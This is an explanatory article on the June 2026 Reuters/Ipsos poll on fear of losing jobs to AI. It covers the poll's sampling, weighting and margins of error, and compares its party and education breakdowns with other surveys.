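# The June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos Poll on Americans' Fear of Losing Jobs to AI

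## The poll and how it was carried out

In June 2026, the polling and market research company Ipsos surveyed 4,531 American adults online for the news agency Reuters. Of those surveyed, 53% said they were concerned that artificial intelligence (AI) would put them or someone in their household out of work. Jason Lange and Courtney Rozen reported the AI results on June 10 in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

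AI and jobs had been in the news for weeks. In May the software firm Intuit announced large layoffs while shifting its focus towards AI, and students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, when he discussed AI's impact at their graduation. Elected leaders and Pope Leo XIV had warned about AI's use in propaganda and war.

Ipsos (2026) published a 19-page topline, which gives the exact wording of each question and the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. It contains most of what an outsider can check about the poll. The topline shows that the 53% is a net, meaning the combined total for several answer options, in this case "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned". It therefore includes both people who are mildly uneasy and people who expect to lose their job next month.

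The topline also shows that the poll ran from June 3 to June 8. Ipsos (2026) gives the same dates in a press release dated June 8, which covers the first batch of results, on President Trump, the cost of living and Iran. Reuters reported that the poll ended on Monday, which was June 8. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*, a rewritten version of the Reuters story, wrongly gives the end date as June 9. It also calls the poll a six-day survey, and six days of interviewing from June 3 end on June 8.

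### Where the respondents came from

The respondents belonged to KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who answer surveys regularly, which Ipsos has built up over more than two decades. It is a probability panel, meaning that Ipsos picks its members at random and nobody can volunteer to join. Most online polls use volunteers who signed up through an advertisement or a rewards site.

Ipsos recruits people by drawing a random sample each month from the US Postal Service's list of delivery addresses. It samples more heavily from the kinds of household that seldom join or soon leave, such as Hispanic households and those with young adults or little formal education. Each chosen address gets an invitation letter, a reminder postcard and then another letter. Ipsos also calls if it can match a phone number to the address. People can join on paper, by phone or online, and Ipsos tries to sign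 up every member of the household aged 13 or over, according to a methodology statement by Ipsos (2026) for an earlier survey. Until 2009, the company recruited by dialling random telephone numbers, which became less effective as households gave up their landlines.

Ipsos gives chosen households without internet a tablet and pays for a mobile data plan, according to its *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025). This matters more than usual for a poll about AI, because a survey that reached only people who were already online would miss many of those with the least experience of the technology.

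In 2025, the panel had about 61,000 active members in an average month, and about 3% of them left each month. To replace them and keep the panel balanced, Ipsos sampled 635,000 households and recruited 20,354 new members, or about three for every hundred households. These figures are from Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026).

For each survey, Ipsos selects a few thousand panel members. It first compares the whole panel with the US population, using what members said about themselves when they joined. It then gives members of underrepresented groups a higher chance of selection and members of overrepresented groups a lower one, so that the sample roughly resembles the population before anyone answers a question.

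Not everyone Ipsos invites completes the survey. The June topline doesn't give the number of people invited, but for a survey of similar size in October 2025, Ipsos reported that it invited 7,730 members and 5,357 of them (69%) completed it.

Ipsos ran the June poll only in English, so it could not easily include the panel's roughly 3,700 Spanish-language members, who make up about 6% of the total. Ipsos can weight Hispanic adults to their correct share of the result, but the Hispanic respondents are still the ones comfortable in English. A week later, Ipsos used the same panel for a labor force survey, the *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), for which it interviewed in both English and Spanish and adjusted for Hispanic respondents' main language. Leaving out the Spanish-language members probably has little effect on the June poll's headline figure. If the missing group made up 6% of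 adults and were 20 points more worried than everyone else, including them would raise the overall figure by about one point.

### Weighting

After collecting the answers, Ipsos weighted them, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matched the population on known traits. For example, if people without a high school diploma were 6% of a sample but 9% of all adults, each of them would count as one and a half people.

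Ipsos weighted the sample on eight traits: age combined with gender, race and ethnicity, education, region, metropolitan residence, household income, vote in the 2024 presidential election, and party. Weighting on a single trait takes only simple division, but for several traits pollsters usually use a technique called raking. They adjust the weights until the sample matches the target for the first trait, then do the same for the second, which slightly upsets the first, and keep going through the list until the sample matches all the targets. The demographic targets came from the Census Bureau's March 2025 Current Population Survey. The party targets came from the Pew Research Center's large annual reference survey, updated for changes that Ipsos had since seen among its own panelists.

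Democrats in this poll were more worried about AI and jobs than Republicans were, so a sample with too many Democrats would have inflated the 53%. Weighting by party and past vote guards against that, but may slightly reduce accuracy. In *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*, Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of drawing and weighting samples and compared the results with government figures on topics such as housing, health and volunteering. Using either a detailed five-way party measure or the 2024 vote did no harm, but using both, as the June poll did, may have made the non-political estimates slightly worse. The average error ranged only from 2.14 to 2.40 percentage points across everything they tried, so using both can hardly have added more than about a quarter of a point.

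### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. Pollsters normally state it at 95% confidence. If Ipsos drew the sample again and again in the same way, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the figure it would get by putting the same question to every adult. For the June poll the calculation is:

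1.96 × √(1.05 × 0.25 / 4,531) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

The 4,531 is the number of interviews. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion splits evenly, which is when sampling error is largest. For a 53% result the variance would be 0.249, which makes almost no difference to the margin of error. The 1.96 is used because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean.

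The 1.05 is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance of an estimate above that of a simple random sample. Weighting reduces precision because a respondent who counts one and a half times also contributes one and a half times as much random error. Ipsos's 4,531 interviews are therefore about as precise as 4,315 from a simple random sample. The loss is small because Ipsos had balanced the sample beforehand, which left little for the weights to correct. Ipsos reported a design effect of 1.16 for the labor force survey a week later.

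Ipsos gives the margin of error as 1.5 percentage points, which Reuters rounds up to 2. The range around the 53% result is therefore 51.5% to 54.5% with the Ipsos margin, or 51% to 55% with the Reuters margin. Both ranges are above 50%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the majority.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. The poll included 1,338 Democrats, 1,463 Republicans and 1,730 independents and others. The same formula gives margins of 2.7, 2.6 and 2.4 points for these groups, matching those Ipsos reports. The difference between two groups has a wider margin than either group's result, because chance can push the two results in opposite directions. The margin for the gap between Democrats and Republicans is the square root of 2.7² + 2.6², or just under 4 points.

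The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of interviews, so reducing it takes disproportionately more interviews. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,271 people for the ordinary Reuters/Ipsos political poll of May 2026, which had a margin of 2.8 points. The June poll needed more than three and a half times as many interviews to reduce the margin to 1.5 points.

### Errors outside the margin

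These calculations cover only sampling error. Marquette Law School (2026), which ran its own national poll in the same month, warns that this is just one of many sources of error. The others have no simple formula, and some are probably larger.

Nonresponse is an obvious possible source of error. The 69% completion rate covers only people who had already agreed to join the panel and had stayed on it. The research organization NORC, which runs a competing panel, gives an example in which 10% of households join, 60% of those fill in the profile survey, 30% of those remain, and 60% of those complete a given questionnaire. That leaves about 1% of the people originally approached. NORC has a commercial interest in making this point, but its arithmetic is right. Real figures can be nearly as low. The US health agency CDC bought interviews from two probability panels in the summer of 2025 and calculated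 overall response rates of 13.3% and 3.8%. Its tables do not name the panels, and the lower rate would be about 1% if it accounted for members who had dropped out.

A low response rate biases a poll only if the people who decline differ from those who accept on what the poll measures. Barlas and Thomas (2021), in *Who's Left Out?*, checked for such differences in KnowledgePanel. In one recruitment wave in 2019, only 997 of 17,500 sampled addresses produced a recruit. They sent 3,300 of the households that had not joined a short questionnaire with cash enclosed, under a different brand name, and 866 answered. These respondents and the recruits looked alike on most traits, which Barlas and Thomas, who both work for Ipsos, found reassuring.

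Two of the exceptions, party and employment, matter for a poll about jobs and AI. Among recruits, 39% were Democrats and 27% Republicans, compared with 30% and 34% among those who had not joined. The June weighting corrects for that. Recruits were also less likely to work full time (42%, against 49% of the others). Employment status is not among the eight traits in the June weighting, although age, income and education will have corrected for part of the difference. It is hard to say whether having too few full-time workers raises or lowers the 53%, because full-time workers have jobs to lose, but a retired parent can also worry about a working son or daughter at home.

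Probability panels are clearly more accurate than samples of volunteers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each type on 28 questions whose true answers were available from government data. Estimates of how large the error is in probability panels seem to conflict. Coopersmith and colleagues put KnowledgePanel's average error at a little over 2 percentage points. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, pooled 44 studies from 12 countries, at least 11 of them on KnowledgePanel or its predecessor, and found an average error of 23%.

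Much of the disagreement comes from measuring error in different units. Ivanovska and colleagues measured relative bias, which is the error divided by the true value. If 10% of adults smoke and a panel puts it at 12.3%, Ipsos would describe the error as 2.3 points, while Ivanovska and colleagues would describe it as 23%. Taking 23% of 53 and concluding that the poll could be off by 12 points would be a mistake. They also found smaller errors for questions with ordered answers, such as a scale from "very" to "not at all" concerned, and larger errors for sensitive topics.

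Averages can hide large errors on individual questions, though. In the government's main health survey, 6.4% of adults had gone without medical care in the past year because of the cost. The two panels that CDC hired put this at 16.2% and 14.2%, after applying their own weights. For difficulty in taking part in social activities, the government figure was 11.8%, and the panels had 28.3% and 23.9%. Some of the gap may be due to candor, since interviewers carry out the government survey and people admit more to a screen than to a person. Still, both questions are about hardship, and worry about losing one's livelihood is a fairly similar subject. No government agency counts the people who fear losing their jobs to AI, so there is no benchmark for the 53%, and all the evidence on its accuracy is indirect.

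Panel members complete between one and two surveys a month, and answering questions about a subject may lead them to notice it, read about it and form opinions they would not otherwise have had. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021), in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, tested for it on the Pew Research Center's own panel. They asked 1,000 randomly chosen members no questions about news for 11 months and invited the other 10,855 to six surveys on the subject. If the questions had raised interest, the second group should have followed public affairs more closely, but 50% of them said they did so most of the time, against 57% of the first group. Amaya and colleagues think that practiced respondents stop exaggerating. They also cite earlier work on KnowledgePanel that found no systematic effect. None of these studies looked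 at opinions about AI, which are newer and presumably less settled than habits of following the news, but conditioning looks like a minor worry here.

Wording matters more, since people can answer a question about "concern" differently from one about what they expect to happen. Probability panels offer some protection. In a review of the research, Langer Research Associates (2026) quotes a finding that members of these panels pay more attention than volunteers do and are less swayed by changes in wording. But wording can still affect their answers, and a better sample does not make a question about concern equivalent to one about expectations.

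The order of the questions may have raised concern about AI taking jobs. The AI items start on page 16 of the topline, near the end of what Ipsos has published from a long political questionnaire. Respondents had already rated Trump's handling of the economy, inflation and their own cost of living, and had given their views on the military strikes against Iran and whether gas prices would rise as a result. They had then answered several questions on the files about Jeffrey Epstein, the accused sex trafficker, including one on whether the files had lowered their trust in the country's "political and business leaders". Earlier questions can affect later answers by bringing certain thoughts to mind, and these would have brought up money trouble and powerful people escaping the consequences of their actions. To test for this effect, Ipsos would have had to ask a random half of the sample the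 AI questions first, and the topline shows no sign that it did.

Ipsos held back some questions for later release, including a block between the Epstein questions and the first AI question, so outsiders cannot tell what respondents had read just before the AI questions. In the published order, Ipsos first asked respondents about their own use of AI, then about their concern over its increased use in general, then another withheld question, and then the question about their household. This order slightly encouraged respondents who had just said they were concerned about AI in general to give the same answer again.

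## What the poll found

The AI questions are on pages 16 and 17 of the June 10 release of the topline. Ipsos asked respondents how concerned they were, if at all, about the increased use of AI, the possibility that AI "will put me or someone in my household out of work" (the household question), and the possibility that it will eliminate jobs in some professions (the professions question). The table gives the answers as percentages of all adults.

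| | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not very concerned | Not at all concerned | Not sure | Skipped | Concerned (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household question | 27 | 25 | 22 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 53 |
| Professions question | 41 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 75 |
| Increased use of AI | 38 | 35 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 73 |

Forty percent of respondents said the statement "I regularly use Artificial Intelligence (AI)" described them well.

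### The household question

The published figures for the two "concerned" answers to the household question, 27% and 25%, add up to 52%, but the published total is 53% because of rounding. Ipsos rounds every published figure to a whole number, and it evidently adds the exact figures before rounding the total. For example, if 27.4% were very concerned and 25.3% somewhat concerned, the total would be 52.7%, which rounds to 53%. The exact total must be at least 52.5% to round up to 53%, and it must be below 53% because the two parts are below 27.5% and 25.5%. Rounding also explains why the 41% and 33% in the professions question have a published total of 75%.

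Among respondents, 27% were "very" concerned and 25% were "somewhat" concerned. Reuters used the word "fear" in its headline, which describes the "very" concerned group better than the other. Ipsos set no time limit in the question and did not ask how likely respondents thought job loss was.

Reuters wrongly reported that 37% of respondents "did not worry about this at all". That figure combines two answers, "not very concerned" (22%) and "not at all concerned" (15%), so it makes the group with no concern look about two and a half times as large as it is.

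Ipsos made a similar mistake with another question from the same poll, about data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. *Artificial Intelligence*, Ipsos' August 20, 2026 summary of its polling on AI, states in one place that 44% of Americans "strongly oppose" data centers. In the poll, 24% strongly opposed building new ones and 21% somewhat opposed it. Ipsos describes the 44% correctly elsewhere on the same page.

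The 53% is a share of all adults, including those who do not work. One respondent, Loren Smith of South Bend, Indiana, is 72 and retired (Reuters, 2026). The share of workers who are concerned about their own jobs could be higher or lower, and Ipsos has not published results by employment status. Reuters reported that the worry was spread fairly evenly by age, gender and education, but gave no percentages. If people in their late sixties and older were about as worried as other adults, many of them were probably thinking of someone else in the household or expressing a general unease about AI.

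The 53% who were concerned is a share of all respondents, including the 10% who were unsure or skipped the question. Among those who gave an opinion, 53 / (53 + 37), or about 59%, were concerned. The 59% figure is fairer for comparison with a poll that did not offer "not sure" as an answer.

### Jobs in general, and AI in general

Three quarters of adults were concerned that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions, and 41% were very concerned. Reuters left this result out of its June 10 story, although it is the poll's broadest measure of concern about AI and jobs.

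Concern about jobs in some professions was 22 points higher than concern for respondents' own households, so at least 22% of adults were concerned only about the professions. Most of these people had made up their minds about their own households, since the share answering "not sure" was almost the same on both questions. The share answering "not very concerned" was 13% on the professions question and 22% on the household question, and the share answering "not at all concerned" was 4% and 15%.

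The gap could have several causes, and the published results don't show how much each contributed. In some households nobody has a job to lose. The professions question is also much easier to agree with, because a respondent needs to think of only one occupation that AI might shrink, even if it isn't their own. Some respondents presumably accepted that AI would destroy jobs but thought their own line of work was safe.

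In the poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about the increased use of AI, up slightly from 68% in 2023, but their concerns were not necessarily about jobs. Lauren Hayes, a clinical psychologist in Washington state, told Reuters she was concerned because a few clients had told her they consulted AI about their anxiety between therapy sessions, and she worried about the quality of the help rather than employment. The 73% figure is therefore a poor measure of worry about jobs, even though it is close to the result for the professions question.

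### How many people use AI

Reuters reported that 40% of Americans use AI regularly, but most of that group said this described them only "somewhat well". That answer came from 25% of adults, while 9% said "very well" and 6% said "extremely well". Another 26% said "not too well", 32% said "not at all well", and 3% skipped the question.

Ipsos counts "somewhat well", the middle of the five answers, as a "well" answer. Without it, the share of regular users would be 15% instead of 40%. Ipsos also did not define "regularly", so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe every Sunday could have chosen any of several answers. In separate polling that Ipsos summarized in August, 24% of Americans said they used AI tools "often", up from 17% the previous fall. This suggests that the 40% includes many occasional users.

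In the poll, 73% of adults were concerned about the increased use of AI and 40% said they used it regularly, so at least 12 or 13% must have been concerned regular users, and the share was probably much higher. Ipsos has not broken down the household question by AI use, so the published results do not show whether users were more or less worried about their jobs than other people.

### The questions Ipsos released later

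Ipsos later published a 35-page version of the topline with most of the questions it had held back, including those respondents saw just before the AI questions. After the Epstein questions, Ipsos had asked about NASA, rocket companies, mining on the moon, respondents' own investments, and whether they would buy shares in SpaceX. It then asked several questions about data centers.

The questions about data centers may have influenced the answers on jobs. Ipsos told respondents that data centers run AI among other services, and asked whether they would support or oppose one in their community. By the time respondents reached the household question, many had just said they opposed something connected with AI. The space questions were less likely to influence the answers.

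The main new result on AI is that 77% of adults were concerned that the power it requires could make electricity more expensive, the highest figure for any of the four concern questions. Of all adults, 48% were very concerned, 28% somewhat, 9% not very, 3% not at all and 9% not sure, while 2% skipped the question. By comparison, 27% were very concerned about a job in their household. Almost every household pays for electricity, but only some include a worker whose job AI might plausibly do. People were also thinking about prices, since gasoline had averaged over $4 a gallon for more than two months. Mark Thompkins, a 65-year-old project manager at a telecom company, told Reuters that his electric bills were already high.

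Ipsos also asked how well respondents' views matched the statement that rapid growth in the use of AI is mainly a good thing for the country. Thirty-six percent said it matched their views well, including 26% who chose "somewhat well". Sixty-one percent said it did not, including 30% who chose "not at all well".

Data centers were unpopular too. 21% of adults supported building new ones in the US, 44% opposed it and 32% did neither. For a data center in their own community, support fell to 14% and opposition rose to 57%. Reuters wrote that just 14% were "okay with" one being built near them, but this leaves out the 28% who neither supported nor opposed it and may also have been okay with it. Few Americans seem to expect data centers to make up for jobs lost elsewhere. When Ipsos asked a separate question in May 2026, only 27% agreed that AI data centers would contribute significantly to economic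 growth and job creation in their community.

The longer topline still omits a block of questions that came right after the one on professions, so the June poll may have more results on AI. Reuters/Ipsos ran a separate poll in September. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that nearly three in four respondents to that poll said tech companies were not doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half said slowing down AI development would be good.

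### Differences between the parties

Ipsos published every question broken down by party. In the table below, the figures in brackets are the percentages who were very concerned.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned: household question | 61 (35) | 47 (21) | 51 (27) |
| Concerned: professions question | 84 (52) | 72 (33) | 70 (39) |
| Concerned: increased use of AI | 80 (47) | 71 (32) | 70 (37) |
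| Concerned: electricity prices | 84 (58) | 76 (42) | 72 (46) |
| Rapid growth of AI is mainly good | 30 | 45 | 33 |
| Regularly use AI | 38 | 41 | 39 |

On the household question, Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned. The margin of error for this gap is just under 4 points, so the true gap is probably between 10 and 18 points. Rounding could add or remove another point. If there were no true gap, chance would produce one this large in far fewer than one in a million polls.

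The whole gap in concern between Democrats and Republicans comes from people who were very concerned, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans. In both parties, 26% were somewhat concerned. Among Republicans, 21% were not at all concerned, compared with 12% of Democrats. Overall, Republicans were almost evenly split, with 47% concerned and 46% not.

Among independents and others, 51% were concerned, which is closer to the Republican share than the Democratic one, partly because more of them gave no opinion. In this group, 11% were unsure and 4% skipped the question, roughly double the rate among supporters of either party. Among people who gave an opinion, 66% of Democrats, 60% of independents and others, and 51% of Republicans were concerned. Counting everyone, the gap between independents and Republicans is 4 points, only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 3.5 points, and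 rounding alone could account for the excess.

Of the four questions about concern, the household question had the largest gap between the parties (14 points) and the electricity question the smallest (8 points), counting everyone who was concerned. When only those who were "very concerned" are counted, the professions question had the largest gap, at 19 points, and the household question had the smallest. Many Republicans answered "somewhat concerned" to the professions question where Democrats answered "very", and combining the two answers hides that difference. Reuters described concern about electricity prices as similar across Republicans, Democrats and independents, which slightly understates the partisan difference, since the 8-point gap between the two parties is about twice its margin of error.

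All of these gaps are small compared with others in the poll, though. Among Republicans, 79% approved of Trump's performance as president and 76% approved of the military strikes on Iran, compared with 3% and 9% of Democrats. The gap on the household question is closer to the one for professional basketball, where 37% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans were fans. In Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers*, Clifford Young and Bernard Mendez describe both parties' views on AI as mixed but more negative than positive. At least half of each party's supporters were unsure which party's approach to AI they preferred. Young and Mendez warn that the issue could still become more divisive.

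Differences in AI use do not explain why Democrats were more worried. In the poll, 38% of Democrats, 41% of Republicans and 39% of everyone else said they used AI regularly, and the 3-point gap between the parties is within its margin of error.

Education does not explain the gap between the parties either. Reuters reported that concern about jobs in the household was fairly even across education levels. It also mentioned, in reporting the party results, that Democrats attract more college graduates and that Republicans have gained working-class voters, but having more graduates should not make a party noticeably more worried.

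A more likely explanation is that people's view of the economy depends partly on whether their party holds the White House. Only 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of the economy, against 66% of Republicans, and people who think the economy is in bad hands may also be quicker to imagine losing a job. Trump's administration has made rapid AI development a priority, which gives Republicans a reason to view the technology more favorably and Democrats a reason to distrust it. The 15-point gap on whether rapid growth in AI is good for the country fits this explanation, but the explanation is a guess because the poll did not ask people why they were concerned.

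The parties split the same way three months later. YouGov's September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covered AI's risks in general, and the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans was wider than the gap on any of the June questions about concern.

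## AI use differs by education, fear of job loss does not

In the June poll, 50% of college graduates said they regularly used AI, compared with 34% of people without degrees. Reuters reported, however, that concern about someone in the household losing a job to AI was spread "fairly evenly" by age, gender and education.

The word "apparently" is needed because Reuters gave no percentages for the fear, and the topline from Ipsos has no columns for education.

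### Checking the figures

The figures for AI use, 50% of graduates and 34% of other adults, are consistent with the overall 40%. They average to 40% if graduates make up 37.5% of adults (0.375 × 50 + 0.625 × 34 = 40), and because the figures are rounded, any share between about 31% and 44% would fit. A little over a third of American adults have a bachelor's degree, which is within that range.

Ipsos did not publish the number of graduates it interviewed, so the margin of error for the 16-point gap in AI use depends on an assumed number. If graduates were 37.5% of the sample, there were about 1,700 of them and 2,830 other respondents. With the poll's design effect of 1.05, the margins are 2.4 points for graduates and 1.8 points for everyone else, and the margin for the gap is √(2.4² + 1.8²), or 3 points. The true gap is probably between 13 and 19 points. The margin would still be about 3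 points if graduates were 30% or 50% of the sample.

"Fairly evenly" could describe a much wider range of gaps. Reuters used similar language for the 8-point party gap on electricity prices, so graduates and other adults could differ by as much on the household question. If 48% of graduates and 56% of other adults were concerned, the total would still be 53%. Other surveys give a better idea of how evenly the fear is spread.

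### Why graduates use AI more

The gap in AI use between graduates and non-graduates is wider in surveys of workers than in the June poll. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked employed people whether they had used AI in their job in the past 12 months. Among graduates, 58.7% had, compared with 22.9% of those without a degree, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll from March, found that 50% of employed graduates and 22% of other workers were using AI to help do their jobs. The gap was probably narrower in the June poll because its question covered all adults and any kind of use, including retired people and those who use a chatbot only at home.

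Graduates use AI more partly because they do more of their work on computers. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 64% of employed graduates said their work involved computers a lot, compared with 38% of employed people without a degree. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. Use was highest for analyzing data, interpreting information and writing, and lowest for manual work and work directly with people or equipment.

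Employers also affect who uses AI. In the Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025, 31% of workers with a graduate degree said their employer encouraged them to use AI, against 8% of those with a high school education or less. According to the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, 62% of employees with at least a bachelor's degree could often or always choose how to complete their tasks, against 48% of those with a high school education or less. Employees with that freedom were more likely to use AI (30% against 20%).

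These reasons have little to do with whether AI threatens the job. A clerk whose employer bans chatbots may never use one and still lose the job to software the employer buys. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers use AI less than the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up would suggest. Low use is therefore a poor sign that a job is safe, and there is no strong reason to expect fear of job loss to vary with use.

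### Worry about one's own job

The Federal Reserve's survey has the most detailed figures by education. They cover only workers, and the AI questions are about the respondent's own job and career. All figures are percentages.

| Education | Used generative AI at work in past month | AI will improve my career | Worried AI will replace my job |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 10 | 12 | 17 |
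| Some college or technical degree | 17 | 17 | 21 |
| Associate degree | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| Bachelor's degree | 34 | 25 | 23 |
| Graduate degree | 43 | 29 | 20 |

AI use more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom row. Worry about job loss stays between 17% and 23%, and is lower among people with graduate degrees than among those with only a bachelor's. So the contrast Reuters reported also appears in a separate survey with different wording.

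The same pattern appears in the Quinnipiac poll, where 30% of employed graduates and 30% of other workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. But workers without a degree gave the strongest answers more often. Among them, 12% were very concerned and 53% were not concerned at all, compared with 7% and 41% of graduates. Quinnipiac interviewed only 800 employed people, so the margins of error for these gaps are roughly 5 and 9 points. The 5-point gap in "very concerned" answers could easily be chance, but the 12-point gap in "not concerned at all" answers probably isn't. Graduates seem more likely to be mildly uneasy and less likely to dismiss the idea completely.

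One poll seems to contradict this. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) of 2,585 registered voters, conducted June 1–4, found that people with less education were more concerned about AI replacing their jobs. About 40% of those with a high school education or less were "very concerned", as were about 38% of all those without a degree. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the figure for all voters was roughly 36%. If 40% of the sample were graduates, about 33% of graduates would have been very concerned, 5 points below the rest, which is the same gap as in the Quinnipiac poll.

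Fear of job loss may therefore be even across education levels when pollsters combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned, but slightly stronger among people without degrees when they count only "very" concerned. In the June poll, 27% of respondents were very concerned about their household. A breakdown of that figure by education could help settle this, but Ipsos has not published one.

### More exposed, but more hopeful

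Graduates have more reason than others to expect AI to affect their work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* used a score of AI exposure that combines six earlier measures and sets the average occupation at zero. The mean score was 1.07 for graduates and 0.23 for all workers. Among people aged 22 to 27, it was 1.00 for graduates and −0.61 for those without a four-year degree.

The AI company Anthropic reached a similar result with a measure based partly on how people use its chatbot, Claude. The measure counts a task as exposed if AI could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. It gives full weight to tasks Claude does by itself and half weight to tasks where Claude assists a person. People with graduate degrees made up 17.4% of workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, but 4.5% of workers in jobs with no measured exposure, such as cooks and bartenders.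 According to Pew Research Center, 7% of graduates were in the least exposed jobs in 2022, compared with a third of workers with only a high school diploma.

Graduates are more exposed to AI but not clearly more worried about it, probably because they more often see it as a help. *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace* reports on a June 2026 Ipsos survey for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, in which workers chose the statement closest to their view of how AI would affect their own job. Among graduates, 46% said AI was unlikely to replace their job and would improve it by helping with some tasks, compared with 19% of workers with a high school education. The Federal Reserve found a similar pattern. Among workers with a high school education or less, 17% worried that AI would replace them and 12% thought it would improve their career. Among those with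 graduate degrees, 20% worried about being replaced and 29% thought AI would improve their career.

Some evidence suggests that graduates are right to be hopeful. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, also used records of Claude conversations and found greater exposure in high-paying jobs that need more education. Wages tended to be higher where AI assisted workers and lower where it did the task itself. This is only a correlation. Bick and colleagues also point out that software that sorts chatbot conversations into tasks usually can't tell the user's occupation, and they think exposure estimates built this way are probably inaccurate for individual occupations. But the Pew figures also show that graduates are more exposed, so that broad finding does not depend on chatbot records.

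Differences by income also suggest that the benefits of AI can outweigh exposure to it. In the Quinnipiac poll, between 30% and 32% of workers in each household income group up to $200,000 were concerned about their own jobs. Above $200,000, only 21% were concerned, although 62% used AI in their jobs, by far the highest share of any income group. These workers may worry less because they find AI especially useful or because they have more savings to fall back on, and the poll cannot separate these explanations.

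Another reason fear of job loss doesn't differ by education is that education is only a rough guide to a person's job. Fear does differ by occupation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 32% of white-collar workers and 22% of blue-collar workers were concerned about their own job. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of British and American workers, reports that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

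A gap between white-collar and blue-collar workers shrinks when the same workers are divided by education, because many people without degrees also work in offices and shops. In the Economic Policy Institute's data, 81% of young graduates had professional, managerial, office or sales jobs, compared with 40% of young workers without a degree. If those shares held for all workers, a 10-point gap between white-collar and blue-collar workers would become a gap of about 4 points between graduates and everyone else (0.41 × 10). Anthropic's ten most exposed occupations also include some office jobs open to people without degrees, such as customer service representative and data entry clerk.

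### Whose job are people worried about?

Asking about the whole household also narrows any gap between graduates and others. A cleaner married to an accountant may be worried about the accountant's job, and the accountant may be worried about the cleaner's. But graduates tend to live with other graduates, so this effect could not remove a large gap. The Federal Reserve and Quinnipiac asked people only about their own jobs and still found little difference, so the household wording isn't needed to explain the result.

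If anything, the household question should have made people without degrees look less worried, because a smaller share of them have jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 60% of adults without a degree were employed, compared with 68% of graduates.

More likely, some people answered the household question with AI's effect on the whole country in mind. Graduates and others have fairly similar views on that. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of graduates and 68% of other adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities. Among white adults, the only group for which CBS News (2026) published results by education, 73% of graduates and 66% of the rest expected fewer jobs. In the Groundwork survey, two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) describes that view as consistent across education levels,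 even though the same workers disagreed widely about their own jobs. If this general pessimism affected people's answers about their households, it would have raised concern by a similar amount in both groups.

The party results can help test this idea. In the Quinnipiac poll, about the same share of employed Democrats (24%) and Republicans (26%) were concerned about their own job. But 78% of Democrats thought AI would reduce job opportunities in general, compared with 61% of Republicans, a gap of 17 points. The June household question had a gap of 14 points, so its answers split by party much as opinions about the country do. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac used telephone interviewers and its groups of employed Democrats and Republicans were small.

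In the Federal Reserve's survey, 24% of workers aged 30 to 44 worried about being replaced, compared with 14% of those aged 60 or over. Reuters found that fear of a job loss in the household did not decline with age in this way, which suggests that many older people were not answering about a job of their own.

At least 22% of adults in the June poll were concerned about some professions but not about their own household, so general pessimism can't fully explain why fear of job loss is similar across education levels. Most likely, graduates' greater exposure to AI and greater optimism roughly cancel out when they think about their own jobs, while pessimism about the economy raises concern among both graduates and non-graduates. Ipsos could check this by publishing answers to the household question for each combination of education, employment and AI use.

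### Why education cannot explain the party gap

The Democrats' larger share of graduates cannot explain their greater worry. The part of the party gap that comes from education is the difference in the parties' shares of graduates multiplied by the difference in fear between graduates and everyone else. If graduates and others are equally afraid, the second difference is zero, so education contributes nothing to the gap.

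Education's effect on the party gap stays small even if "fairly evenly" covers a real difference in worry between graduates and other people. If the share of graduates were 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and graduates were 8 points more worried than other people, education would account for 0.20 × 8, or 1.6 points, of the 14-point gap. Graduates would have to be 70 points more worried to account for all of it. And if people without degrees are the more worried group, as the Center Square poll suggests, education slightly narrows the party gap.

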